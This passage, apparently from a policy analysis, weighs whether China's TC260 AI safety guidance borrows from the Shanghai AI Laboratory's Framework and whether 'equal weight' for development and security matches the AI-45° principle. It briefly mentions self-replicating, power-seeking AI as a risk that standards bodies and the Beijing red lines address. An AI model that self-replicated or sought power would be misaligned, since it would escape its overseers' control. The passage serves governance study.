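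The timing of the documents is weak evidence that the Framework influenced TC260's guidance. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the guidance each came out about two months after an edition of the Framework, but the Laboratory publishes around a conference in July and TC260 during a cybersecurity week in September, so the same gap would appear if neither had read the other's work. TC260 also described self-replicating, power-seeking AI in September 2024, ten months before Framework 1.0. The red lines that scientists agreed in Beijing in March 2024 cover the same two behaviours and could have influenced both TC260 and the Laboratory.

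For now, it is safer to say that TC260's grading system resembles the Framework than that it borrows heavily from it. If TC260 had borrowed heavily, the grading system would probably include some of the Framework's more distinctive parts, such as the threat source or the three zones. Instead, it uses other factors and five levels. The similarities are mostly in the list of dangers, which experts in many countries now share.

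### Is "equal weight" the same as 45 degrees?

China's official formula is that development and security deserve equal weight. The foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated it in September 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). The formula sounds much like the AI-45° principle, but "development" and "security" are broader terms than "capability" and "safety".

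"Development" includes the growth of industry and the spread of AI through the economy. The May policy aims for 70% adoption of agents and similar systems across major industries by 2027. China could reach that target with today's models, and so develop a great deal with no rise in capability. The Chinese word for "security", *anquan*, also means safety, and officials use it for everything from political stability to the supply of chips. Less illegal content and more domestic chips could therefore count as progress on security even if models had become harder to control.

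The weights aren't quite equal either. When TC260 gives the formula in version 3.0, the same sentence makes promoting innovation the "first priority" and preventing risk the starting point and ultimate purpose of its work. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to development in both rhetoric and practice. Wen rejects a "fixed balance point" and says the level of safety measures should depend on the specific risks that emerge. His view is hard to reconcile with a 45-degree line, but it fits the Framework's zones well.

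The formula also predates the principle, appearing in the 2023 rules on generative AI a year before Zhou's speech, so Zhou may have been giving technical form to an idea that officials already favoured. The clearest official support for the principle is still a remark in a speech, Huo Fupeng's praise at the World AI Conference in July 2025. TC260 doesn't mention the principle in the section of version 3.0 that sets out its own principles, and it is unclear whether any other official text cites it.
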